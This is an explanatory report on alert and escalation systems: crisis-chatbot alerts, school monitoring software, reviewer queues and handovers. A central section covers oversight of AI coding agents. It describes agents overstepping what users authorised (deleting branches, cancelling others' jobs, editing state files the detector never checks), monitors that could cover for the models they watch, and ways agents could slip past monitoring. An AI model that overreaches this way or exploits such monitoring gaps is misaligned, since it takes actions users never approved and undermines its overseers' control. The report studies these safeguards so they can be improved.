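| Fall and crash detection | Not always. Crash Detection is on by default, and Fall Detection comes on automatically for owners who give their age as 55 or over. Owners can switch off both. | Yes, until the call goes out. After that, they have to explain to the dispatcher. | Yes, if they notice the alarm |
| Check-in calls | Yes, when they enrol | Not directly, but they can reassure the social worker who rings | Usually when the social worker rings or visits |
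| School monitoring | Usually not. The school decides. | No | Often only when staff or police question them |

People can cancel an alarm only if they know about it. Many of the Colorado skiers had never chosen Crash Detection and did not know that their phones had called 911. People who enrol in a check-in service can say in advance what it should do if they don't answer. For instance, they can ask it to ring a neighbour with a key after two missed calls, before it sends the police.

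Students have the least control. At a school in West Palm Beach, two students typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and then deleted it, but Lightspeed had already flagged it. Another student told Lurye that staff took the two away about five minutes later. Deleting a threat doesn't prove it was a joke, and a cancel button would be useless against a student planning an attack. Asking that student to confirm the threat could also give them time to hide the evidence.

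These objections are much weaker for self-harm. Crisis counsellors already ask callers directly about suicide, and a student who says yes can help choose which adult to tell. For threats against others, a staff member who knows the students can read the whole conversation before anyone calls the police, unless the law requires an immediate report.

RAND recommends telling students and their families about the software. Students who know about it may move their private conversations to other devices, so the software would catch fewer real cases. But if schools keep it secret, some students will discover it only when they are called in over a joke or an essay, and they may then be less willing to confide in the adults meant to help them.

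## Filtering alerts before they reach a person: AI agent oversight

An alert about an AI agent doesn't have to go to a person at once. Software can stop the agent's command before it runs and let the agent try something else. Unlike a police visit to a student, which can't be undone, a needless block doesn't frighten anyone or reveal secrets. The alert can therefore go to a second, more careful check, and then back to the agent.

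Under the cost rule, the threshold for blocking an agent can therefore be much lower than the one for calling a person.

### How auto mode handles an action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Auto mode gives that job to a detector. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in a terminal or code editor now start in auto mode on every plan. Anthropic describes what happens to each action:

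1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check. So do edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review them later.
2. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a fast first check. A language model answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the first check flags the action, the same model considers it again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides.
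4. If the second check also goes against the action, the agent receives a refusal with the reason, and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block.
5. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and the user takes over. If the program is running with no user to ask, it shuts down.

The detector has to judge both whether an action is dangerous and whether the user asked for it. If a user says "clean up old branches", the agent must not delete branches on the team's server, because the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer. Some actions are forbidden whatever the user says. Since August 2026 these have included sending code or passwords to outsiders, and organisations can add their own.

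The detector receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic removes the explanations because a persuasive one could sway the detector, and the results because they may contain instructions planted by an attacker. In its tests, including both made the detector worse at catching agents that overreached. But without them, the detector often can't determine where the agent got a piece of information. For example, if an agent cancels job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the detector can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

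*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a rough version of auto mode that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built before auto mode existed. A small model approved the routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent the sensitive ones to a person over Slack. Auto mode instead sends the sensitive ones back to the agent and alerts a person only when that repeatedly fails in a session.

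### What each check gets wrong

Anthropic measured the detector's false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses, meaning dangerous actions the detector lets run, on 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
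|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check clears about 95% of the first check's false alarms. It also clears about 11% of the overreaching actions that the first check correctly flagged, so the miss rate rises from 6.6% to 17%.

The 17% miss rate is a rough estimate because it comes from nine misses in 52 cases. The true rate for actions like these could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for software to detect.

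In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the detector identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the detector's instructions but found no version that fixed this without doing more harm than good.

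### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

The share of blocks that are justified depends on the base rate of dangerous actions, which Anthropic hasn't published. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous.

| | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 9.3 | about 850 | 1.1% |
| Both checks | 8.3 | about 40 | 17% |

The second check prevents about 810 false alarms but lets through one more dangerous action. That seems a poor trade if a false alarm only makes the agent retry a command, because 810 retries take less work than rebuilding a deleted database.

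But false alarms also count towards the limits that bring in a person. If the first check decided alone, a session would collect twenty needless refusals after about 235 actions on average, compared with about 5,000 with both checks. With only the first check, an engineer who left an agent running overnight would find that it had stopped before midnight, and might well turn the checks off. Before auto mode became the default, Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks disabled.

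The limit of three refusals in a row, by contrast, keeps an agent from trying again and again until something works. If the detector misses 17% of dangerous actions and an overeager agent makes three independent attempts at the same one, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 43%.

False alarms come in clusters, because an agent will often respond to the blocking of a harmless command by trying a similar one. Three needless refusals in a row are therefore more likely than they would be if false alarms were independent, when the odds at any given point would be about one in 16 million. A run of three may mean that the agent keeps trying to do something dangerous, or that the detector is mistaking a harmless task for a dangerous one. The user is well placed to tell which, because they know what they asked for.

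The number of refusals is weak evidence of how well the detector works. At the technology company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a refusal, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the detector works. False alarms alone could produce that figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, about one in ten sessions of 26 actions would include a refusal even if no agent had done anything wrong.

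### Why a stress test found 81% misses

An independent test gave a much worse result. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 maintenance requests that were clear about the aim but often vague about the target. The requests were to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. In one, the user wants to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", while other people's jobs with very similar names are running on the same system.

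The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected things the user had not authorised it to touch. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, or 81%.

| Unauthorised actions | Number | Allowed | Share allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the detector | 91 | 64 | 70% |
| Edits inside the project folder, which auto mode doesn't check | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81% |

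The unchecked edits account for part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic exempts these edits because they are usually ordinary programming. In the test, though, the project folder also held files recording which jobs and stored objects existed, and the agent often edited those files directly when it couldn't find the usual command.

Most of the gap remains even without the actions the detector didn't check, since it missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it did check. The requests were all about consent, the issue the detector most often got wrong in Anthropic's data. The test also put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, with names so similar that someone would have to look up the owner to tell them apart. The detector couldn't do that, because it doesn't receive the results of the agent's searches. It was better at stopping commands that affected many targets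 at once than at stopping a precise command aimed at one wrong target.

False alarms also rose, as they did on the hard negatives Abbasi and colleagues tested. The detector blocked 32% of the harmless actions it checked, compared with 0.4% in Anthropic's sample.

Ji and colleagues say that their figure and Anthropic's are not comparable. Neither figure measures auto mode's miss rate in general. Anthropic's sample is closer to the work of a programmer working alone on a well-defined task, but its 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases. The detector is likely to miss considerably more when a team lets agents clean up shared systems on vague instructions.

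The test has its own limits. A language model judged which actions were unauthorised, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. The researchers ran each request once, on one model, in April 2026. The agent finished the task safely in 42 of 128 cases with auto mode and 38 with no checks at all, a difference that could easily be chance.

The detector became stricter when the request concerned live systems instead of test ones, but mainly towards authorised actions. It blocked 35% of these, up from 9%, while the share of unauthorised actions it missed fell only from 88% to 75%. The researchers suggest that auto mode could ask the user to confirm a high-risk action instead of refusing it. This makes sense when the doubt is about consent, because the user can resolve it in a few seconds and a second check by the same model adds little. Such prompts would have to be rare, or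 they would become as constant as the ones auto mode replaced.

### What has changed since

Anthropic has given the detector more information since the stress test. For example, the detector now receives a list of what the user would lose before a command that could discard unsaved work, and is told whether code is about to go to a public or a private place. After these changes, the safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode again with artificial attacks, and the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The attacks were far more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so the 7% miss rate doesn't replace the 17% figure.

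Anthropic also compared auto mode with human approval in real sessions that its safety software had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is limited because users choose their mode. One Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that he uses auto mode for most things but checks every step himself when the agent is working on live infrastructure. If many people do the same, the manual sessions will include more of the work where mistakes are serious. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers avoids this problem because auto mode and the testers judged the same commands.

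Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. These exceptions are sensible because blocking and retrying works only if the detector catches the action in time, and an email can't be taken back once it is sent.

A more basic difficulty is that a command's text doesn't always show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because each project has its own instructions for cleaning up. A detector that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

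The Caper system runs a command before judging it. It saves a snapshot of the agent's sandbox, an isolated environment with no network access, then runs the command there. A language model then reads a short report of what the command changed, which private files it opened and what it tried to send. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so the agent can try another way.

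With Caper, harm occurred in 6.7% of 682 tasks from an existing benchmark, compared with 14.8% for the best of six other systems, which included auto mode. On 102 tasks where the danger was in a tool that the command called, the rates were 7.8% and 35.3%. Caper blocked only 1% of the matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. The researchers built this second set of tasks themselves, around the weakness that Caper addresses, so it probably favors Caper. Restoring a snapshot also can't reverse anything outside the sandbox, so an agent can't rehearse updating a customer database over the network unless someone builds a copy of the database.

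### Reviewing the record afterwards

OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews sessions after the fact, grades what it finds by severity, and sends the more serious cases to a person within 30 minutes. OpenAI says the monitor covers 99.9% of the company's internal coding sessions.

| | Auto mode | OpenAI's internal monitor |
|---|---|---|
| When it checks | Before an action runs | After the agent has acted |
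| What the detector receives | The user's messages and the agent's commands | The whole session, including the agent's reasoning and the results of its commands |
| What follows an alert | A refusal and a retry | Review by a person, if the case is serious enough |
| Main weakness | It judges each action with little context | The harm may already have happened |

A thirty-minute delay is far too long to stop a deletion that takes a second. But a later review can find a pattern that no single action reveals, and it can use the agent's reasoning, which may show what the agent was trying to do. Anthropic calls the two approaches complementary. A rule about actions can still catch an agent that hides its intentions, and a review of the agent's reasoning may expose one whose actions look harmless.

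Every alert that OpenAI's monitor sends to a person takes that person's time, so the monitor has to be far more selective than auto mode. It raised roughly 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, or about seven a day, from tens of millions of sessions. If it had wrongly flagged 0.4% of even 20 million sessions, staff would have received 80,000 false alarms, or more than 500 a day. The workload was manageable because there were so few alerts, but the alert count doesn't measure how many serious cases the monitor missed.

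The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was one of OpenAI's most capable models, so it might share the faults of the agents it monitored, or even cover for them. OpenAI partly addresses this risk by checking each session several times with different models, some of them older.

Long tasks made it more important to monitor whole sessions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that the company's earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access to the model, added whole-session monitoring and other safeguards, and then restored limited access.

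By October 2026 the monitor had grown to four automated layers followed by a human response, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The first layer is a set of probes, small detectors that read the numerical activity inside the model instead of its words. The next three are a language model that reviews the session, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. Like auto mode's second check, these later layers can filter out many false alarms before they reach a person, but each can also dismiss real cases, and those losses add up across layers.

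### Outside judgements of the monitors

Anthropic uses both approaches for its own internal agents. Its *Risk Report* (2026) covers detectors that block actions and automated reviews of the record. It argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (AI models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July 2026.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of AI systems, reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples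 that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and METR did not test the monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that they did not change their conclusions. Other readers can't check the judgement about monitoring because it depends on examples that only METR and Anthropic have.

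Outside evaluators tested OpenAI's monitor more directly and found ways that the company's agents could have slipped past it (Constantin, 2026, *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*). METR believes such a monitor must "withstand deliberate, strategic, and sustained attacks" from the agents it watches, which is a much higher standard than catching an overeager agent. Anthropic's 17% comes from agents that were trying to help and went too far, and the rate for an agent trying to avoid detection could be far higher.

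In November, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce began assessing OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Assessors with such access could examine how the monitor handles individual cases, which METR could not do in its review of Anthropic.

### When the software stops the agent itself

Even a correct alert takes time to have any effect. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites an incident at OpenAI in which the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that, so most of the delay came after the case had reached a person.

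OpenAI has since described faster ways to stop a model. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November 2026, covers monitoring, sandboxes and safeguards that block actions. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI trains models in an environment with no internet connection, and the work stops automatically if the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. The report also states that, for research runs, the company can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

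The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, so a faster switch would have saved little of those two and a half hours unless the reviewer had also decided sooner. The automatic stop removes the wait for a decision. It suits this case because a model in training has no legitimate reason to be on the internet and a false alarm wastes only some computing time. Most dangers that monitors look for are harder to recognise, and in those cases the agent keeps running until a person decides.

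## Getting the case to a person in time

In the OpenAI incident, a person opened the case three minutes after the monitor flagged it. A service with thousands of alerts a day can open cases that quickly only if it has enough reviewers, and the number needed is easy to underestimate.

### How many reviewers the alerts need

If each alert on the invented chatbot took five minutes to review, the 10,445 daily alerts would take 870 hours. That would require 145 reviewers, each doing six productive hours a day. The stricter setting, with about 1,350 daily alerts, would require 19.

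The other 126 reviewers would find 100 more people in danger each day, or one for every 7.6 hours of reading. That time is one of the downsides of a false alarm, and the company should count it when it sets the threshold.

Even 145 reviewers would be too few, because they would have no time to spare when several alerts arrived together. A single reviewer shows the problem most clearly. If alerts arrive at random, the mean wait is

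mean wait = average review time × load / (1 − load)

where the load is the share of the reviewer's working time that the alerts take up. With five-minute reviews, the waits are:

| Load | Mean wait | Alerts that wait more than an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 minutes | 0.1% |
| 80% | 20 minutes | 7% |
| 90% | 45 minutes | 27% |
| 95% | 95 minutes | 52% |
| 99% | over 8 hours | 88% |

Waits grow so sharply because the reviewer can clear a backlog only in spare time. If a burst of alerts adds an hour of work, a reviewer at 80% load needs five hours to catch up. At 95% load, catching up takes 20 hours, and another burst will probably arrive before then. The formula assumes that some reviews take much longer than others. If every review took exactly five minutes, mean waits would be half as long but would rise just as steeply.

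Large teams respond much faster than small ones at the same load, because when one reviewer is stuck on a long case, somebody else can take the next alert. If the chatbot's alerts arrived at the same average rate day and night, they would keep just over 36 reviewers busy at any moment. A staff of 145 could keep almost exactly that many on duty, so a backlog would never clear. A staff of 152 could keep 38 on duty, and the mean wait would be about two minutes, even at a load of 95%.

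Real alerts bunch together, though. Crisis Text Line, a charity that counsels people by text message, gets the most texters at imminent risk between midnight and 4 a.m., according to its *Embracing AI to Save Lives*. If the chatbot's alerts ran 50% above average during those hours and only 38 reviewers were on duty, about 790 alerts would be waiting at 4 a.m. The newest would wait about an hour and three-quarters, well beyond OpenAI's one-hour target for Trusted Contact. The company would have to move reviewers from the day shift to the night.

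### Who pays for a full queue

A company whose queue is full can raise the threshold, rank the alerts by urgency or add staff.

| Response | Effect on the queue | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold | Shorter at once | People in danger whose cases no longer raise an alert |
| Rank by urgency | Same length, in a different order | People whose cases the software wrongly ranks low |
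| Add staff | Shorter once the new reviewers have trained | The company |

Raising the threshold is the easiest choice, partly because the people who lose out don't know it. In the case of the invented chatbot, they are the 100 people a day whom only the original, lower threshold would flag.

Ranking alerts by urgency shifts the waiting from some people to others. Suppose the single reviewer at 95% load always takes the most urgent tenth of alerts first. Those alerts would wait about 5 minutes instead of 95, and the rest would wait 105. If the ranking is right, the extra ten minutes for everyone else is well justified. But if alerts arrive faster than reviewers can clear them, the lowest-ranked cases may never reach a person, as happens to some posts on Meta's platforms.

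Adding staff helps most when the team is small. A second reviewer sharing the queue would cut the mean wait from 95 minutes to about a minute and a half. Each reviewer would then be idle about half the time. This idle time keeps the wait short, though a manager may see it as waste.

A better detector can shorten the queue without missing more real cases. OpenAI estimated that its new classifier for child abuse images would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The same reduction in flags would cut the number of reviewers the invented chatbot needs from 145 to about 75. Developers can also train a system to account for reviewers' workload when choosing which cases to hand over. Both approaches take far longer than moving a threshold, so they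 won't help a company that needs to shorten its queue immediately.

### How Crisis Text Line ranks its queue

When Crisis Text Line started in 2013, its counsellors read every waiting message and decided by instinct whom to answer first, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. The charity then had software look for 50 words, including "die", "cut" and "suicide", in each texter's opening messages. Any match moved the texter to the top of the queue. The software flagged "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" but missed "I am walking towards the bridge".

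Crisis Text Line replaced the list with a model that learned which words and phrases were typical of high-risk texters. The model learned these from the opening messages of people whom counsellors had rated as high risk after talking to them. On more than 45,000 new conversations, the model raised 52% fewer false alarms than the word list, and its miss rate was 13% lower.

By December 2017 the charity had moved to neural networks. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* describes an evening when a viral Instagram post brought in a record number of texters. One wrote that they had just overdosed on lithium. The model put the message at the top of the queue, a counsellor replied within 20 seconds, and emergency services found the texter within an hour. Crisis Text Line reported that the model identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk and the service could now answer 94% of high-risk texters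 in under five minutes.

The case for ranking is strongest when the queue is long and a few people in it can't wait. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that other texters also waited less, probably because counsellors no longer spent time reading through the queue. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes a similar system that flags worrying messages from patients and has cut the wait for a response from 10 hours to under 10 minutes.

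Crisis Text Line's figures don't include the total number of texters the neural networks flagged. This matters because a model that sent half the queue to the top would find most of the people in danger without getting them answered much sooner. If the 94% covers only texters whom the model flagged, then about 81% of those at severe risk were both flagged and answered within five minutes. The charity also didn't publish a comparison of texters' outcomes before and after the change.

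The model used only the opening messages, so a texter who began with an argument at home and meant to mention the pills later would have waited with everyone else. Its training data also left out texters who gave up before anyone answered, because counsellors could rate only the people they had talked to.

### Reports that police could not sort

Ranking works only if the urgent cases look different from the others. American platforms must report child abuse images to the CyberTipline, run by the non-profit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC passes the reports to police in the United States and abroad. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, published in 2024, draws on interviews with 66 people from technology companies, police forces and charities.

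The volume of reports overwhelmed the police, but the researchers concluded that sorting them was the more basic problem. An officer might have two reports, each about a person who had uploaded a single image. One would lead nowhere and the other would uncover a child whom the uploader was still abusing, but the officer could not tell from the reports which to investigate first.

Many companies left fields in the reporting form blank. Some didn't record whether their staff had viewed the reported file. Without that record, American police might need a warrant to open the file under a 2021 court ruling. Others didn't tick the box for memes, images widely shared out of outrage or as a misguided joke, so police had to close those cases one at a time. By the time police reached a report worth pursuing, the company had often deleted the evidence, because the law at the time required it to keep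 the material for only 90 days.

NCMEC was reluctant to publish advice on what a good report should contain. American courts treat it as part of the government, so if it told companies what to look for, a judge might decide that the companies were conducting warrantless searches for the government. The researchers suggested that another organisation publish the advice. Interviewees said the most useful reports included the location of the suspect and the victim, especially the IP address used for the upload, along with the file or chat itself and the time of the incident.

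NCMEC's CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to the *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC marked about 53,000 of them, or one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. More than a tenth of the industry's reports didn't contain enough information to work out where the offence had happened.

AI companies have added to the load. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, about suspected abuse images in AI training data, and none of those reports contained anything the police could act on. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports from the company in the first half of 2026, up from 75,027 a year earlier. OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or file, so these figures aren't counts of offenders.

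In a March 2026 letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, NCMEC complained that many companies boast about how many reports they submit without disclosing that millions of them lack basic information. Meta, which sends more reports than any of its peers, replied that the letter had left out important context. After Grassley opened an inquiry into eight companies, NCMEC told him that each had significantly improved its reporting, according to the committee.

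That improvement suggests that many of the gaps were easy to fix. Until the senator intervened, the companies had little reason to fix them, because the gaps wasted police time rather than their own. A chatbot company that sent its alerts straight to a crisis line or the police would have just as little reason to fix gaps in its alerts, because the people receiving them would have to sort the cases.

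### What should travel with the case

Hospitals have studied this problem because doctors hand over their patients at every change of shift. I-PASS, a widely used American programme, gives them five things to cover. Its name comes from their initials, and each has an equivalent when a chatbot's reviewer passes a user to a counsellor:

| I-PASS element | What the counsellor might receive |
|---|---|
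| Illness severity | Says they will act tonight and has pills at home |
| Patient summary | The most important messages, in the user's own words, with times |
| Action list | Helpline number shown twice and refused; no safety plan yet |
| Situational awareness | Alone until 11 p.m.; may log off if anyone mentions the police |
| Synthesis by receiver | The counsellor restates the situation and confirms that they have taken over |

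*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) tested I-PASS with trainee doctors in nine hospitals, measuring errors across a total of 10,740 admissions before and after the programme began. The doctors learned the five elements and trained in communication, and senior staff observed their handovers. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, or 23%, and preventable harm fell by 30%. Handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after.

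The trial had no comparison group, so other changes in the hospitals may explain part of the improvement. But unpreventable harm hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the later patients were simply healthier. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. Because the programme combined several measures, a company that copied only the five headings might gain less.

Better handovers don't always lead to measurably better health. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) reports on a review of 705 written handovers. Handovers were still more complete 18 months after the I-PASS programme began than before it, but readmissions and several complications did not change significantly. Complications after surgery have many causes besides poor handovers, so I-PASS may have had less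 to prevent in this setting.

A handover also transfers responsibility, and a case is most at risk when each side thinks the other has it. The safest rule is that the sender stays responsible until a named person accepts the case. If a reviewer messages a counsellor and gets no reply within two minutes, the reviewer should try someone else. The last I-PASS element, in which the counsellor repeats the details back, confirms that the counsellor received the message. Software can keep responding to the user in the meantime, but it shouldn't be responsible for the case, because nobody would then be answerable if the transfer failed.

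### A number or a live transfer

When a chatbot shows a helpline number, the user must still decide to call, wait for an answer and explain everything again to a stranger. The company won't find out whether they called. It doesn't need counsellors of its own, but the helpline might need more. If one in ten of the users flagged by the invented chatbot called, crisis lines would receive about 1,000 extra calls a day.

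In a live transfer, a counsellor joins the conversation or the service connects the user directly to one. This spares a desperate person several steps and lets the company know whether anyone answered, but it takes far more staff. If each conversation lasted 40 minutes, transferring every flagged user would take about 1,160 counsellors. If reviewers first picked out the 450 real cases, 50 counsellors would be enough, but those users would have to wait for the review. A service could show every flagged user a helpline number immediately and offer a transfer to those whom a reviewer considers in danger.

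*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides some useful evidence on live transfers from an experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's online shopping platform. In August 2024, 302 randomly chosen customer service workers began supervising an AI system that handled routine chats, while 345 others continued to answer every chat themselves. The study covered 680,676 chats, of which 5.8% were simple enough for the AI.

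Software monitored the AI's chats and transferred a chat to the supervising worker if the customer needed something the AI couldn't do (a technical transfer) or seemed frustrated (an emotional transfer). Workers could also step in whenever they chose. In each case, the worker took over the same chat and was responsible for finishing it. The researchers matched these chats with similar ones that workers in the other group handled from the start.

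| How the chat reached a worker | Chats | Length | Customers who came back within a week | Rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, technical | 4,879 | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software, emotional | 954 | 50% longer | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.93 |
| Worker stepped in | 1,362 | 10% longer | Down 3 points, possibly by chance | Down 0.52 |
| It didn't; the AI finished alone | 3,874 | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

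(Wang and colleagues analysed chat lengths on a logarithmic scale and read the results directly as percentages, which gives 41% for the emotional transfers. The table converts them to ordinary percentages.)

Technical transfers worked well but took some extra time. Emotional transfers went badly, which Wang and colleagues attribute to their timing. The software usually detected frustration late in the chat, whereas technical transfers and those that workers started came much earlier. After an emotional transfer, workers sent about nine messages instead of ten, replied a little more slowly and offered fewer solutions. The researchers suggest that the workers had decided the customer could not be won back.

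The comparison probably makes emotional transfers look worse than they were. Alibaba assigned workers at random, but not chats. Chats were in the emotional group because the customer had become frustrated, while the matched chats were similar only at the start, and many of those customers probably stayed calm. Some angry customers would have given lower ratings no matter who served them. Pay may have mattered too, because workers earned a quality bonus only on chats that the AI couldn't handle. On routine chats they were paid by volume alone, so extra effort with an angry customer earned them nothing.

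Random assignment gives firmer evidence about the whole arrangement. For workers who supervised the AI, ratings fell by 0.41 points across all routine chats, and there was no clear change in how many customers came back. Ratings on their other chats rose by 0.09 points, apparently because the workers switched between conversations less often.

A customer waiting for a refund is very different from someone thinking about suicide, and a trained counsellor might try harder when a user is upset. But crisis chatbots could easily repeat the timing problem, since a detector that waits for an explicit statement of intent may transfer the user only after a long and unhelpful exchange. Taobao's workers could step in early because they had only about three chats open at once. Staff could not follow the hypothetical chatbot's million conversations a day that closely. To transfer users early, its detector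 would have to act on weaker signs, which would mean more false alarms and a longer queue.

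## Keeping responders attentive

A reviewer who opens an alert within minutes can still dismiss a real case. On the invented chatbot, about three of the 72 alerts a reviewer handles in a working day involve imminent danger. People tend to respond less often and look less carefully after many alerts that needed no action, a problem hospital staff call alert fatigue.

Responders' attention can fail in at least three ways. They may stop trusting an alarm that is usually false, overlook real cases because they are rare, or accept whatever the software suggests. A remedy for one problem can make another worse. For example, a responder who learns to trust the detector may be slower to notice when it is wrong.

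### Distrust, rarity and deference

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the "cry wolf" effect by warning volunteers of an electric shock. The warnings came in stages over three minutes, and volunteers could protect themselves at any point before the shock. Most who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began, when they had little basis for deciding except how much they believed it.

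*Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) measured how false alarms change people's responses. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. About nine in ten participants responded at roughly the rate at which alarms were real. Someone who answers a quarter of alarms at random will reach only a quarter of the emergencies. A reviewer who treated the chatbot's alerts this way would open about 450 of the 10,445 alerts and reach 19 of the 450 people in danger. Reviewers whose whole job is to open alerts are unlikely to skip so many, but a social worker or a school official with other duties might.

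People also miss rare things when they have no reason to distrust an alarm. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people looked for target objects in simulated luggage scans. They missed 7% of the targets when half the scans contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Training does not remove the effect. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, specialists missed 30% of cancers when the images were part of their normal clinical work, and 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common.

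*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not clearly change. The rarity of each kind of target matters too. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%. A reviewer who mostly reads about suicide might similarly overlook a threat to someone else.

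Reading a conversation is different from searching an image, so these miss rates may not apply here. But if the chatbot's reviewers dismissed 30% of the real cases they opened, they would miss 135 people a day, compared with the 50 the detector misses.

Deference is the tendency to accept the software's judgement. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. A high score beside a conversation could similarly lead a reviewer to confirm a false alarm, and a low one could lead them to dismiss a real case. A company could hide the score until the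 reviewer has made a first judgement.

### Alarms in hospitals

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, counted more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days from the monitors of 77 intensive care beds. Of the heart-rhythm alarms they checked, 89% were false. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the safety alerts that appeared when they prescribed drugs.

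If nine in ten warnings are irrelevant, a doctor who overrides nine in ten may be right to do so. The override rate is therefore evidence of fatigue only if someone has checked whether the overridden warnings mattered.

False alarms can make staff give up on a system. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an early alert for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) that produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged from it. The developers set the replacement's threshold with alert fatigue in mind, and the new alert caught 76% of cases, below their target of 80%.

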